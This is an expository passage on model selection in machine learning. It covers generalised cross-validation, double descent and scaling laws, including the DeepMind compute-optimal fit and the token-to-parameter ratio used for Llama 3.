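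Generalised cross-validation needs less computation. It divides the training error by (1 − d/n)², where d is the classical degrees of freedom. Patil and colleagues note that it is exact in the limit for ridge regression and other convex penalties as n and D grow together. *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (2026) extends the ridge theory to misspecified linear models. For gradient descent stopped early, however, *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* (2024) proves that generalised cross-validation is inconsistent even when the linear model is correct, while leave-one-out remains accurate along the whole training path.

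### How developers choose the size of a neural network

Double descent seldom directly affects the choice among nested models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that the effect should not appear in ordinary training, where developers stop once the held-out loss stops improving. Curth and colleagues add that machine learning has largely replaced penalties on the number of parameters with held-out error.

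For the largest language models, even held-out comparison is too expensive at full size, since developers can afford only one or a few full training runs. They train many small models instead, fit a curve to the losses and extrapolate, a method known as scaling laws. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did this with more than 400 models. They fitted the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/T^β

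where N is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens, or word pieces, in the training text. E is the loss that no model can avoid. The second term corresponds to approximation error and the third to the cost of finite training data.

Neither term rises with N, so the formula by itself favours the largest model, as training error does. But training takes about 6NT arithmetic operations, so a fixed computing budget forces a choice between more parameters and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in about equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed an earlier 280-billion-parameter model that took about the same computation to train. A 2024 replication attempt could not reproduce their published constants, but its corrected fit supported a similar balance.

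Their balance works out at about 20 tokens per parameter, far too many for a model to fit its training text exactly. Many developers have since used even more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1900 per parameter, and reported that it was still improving.
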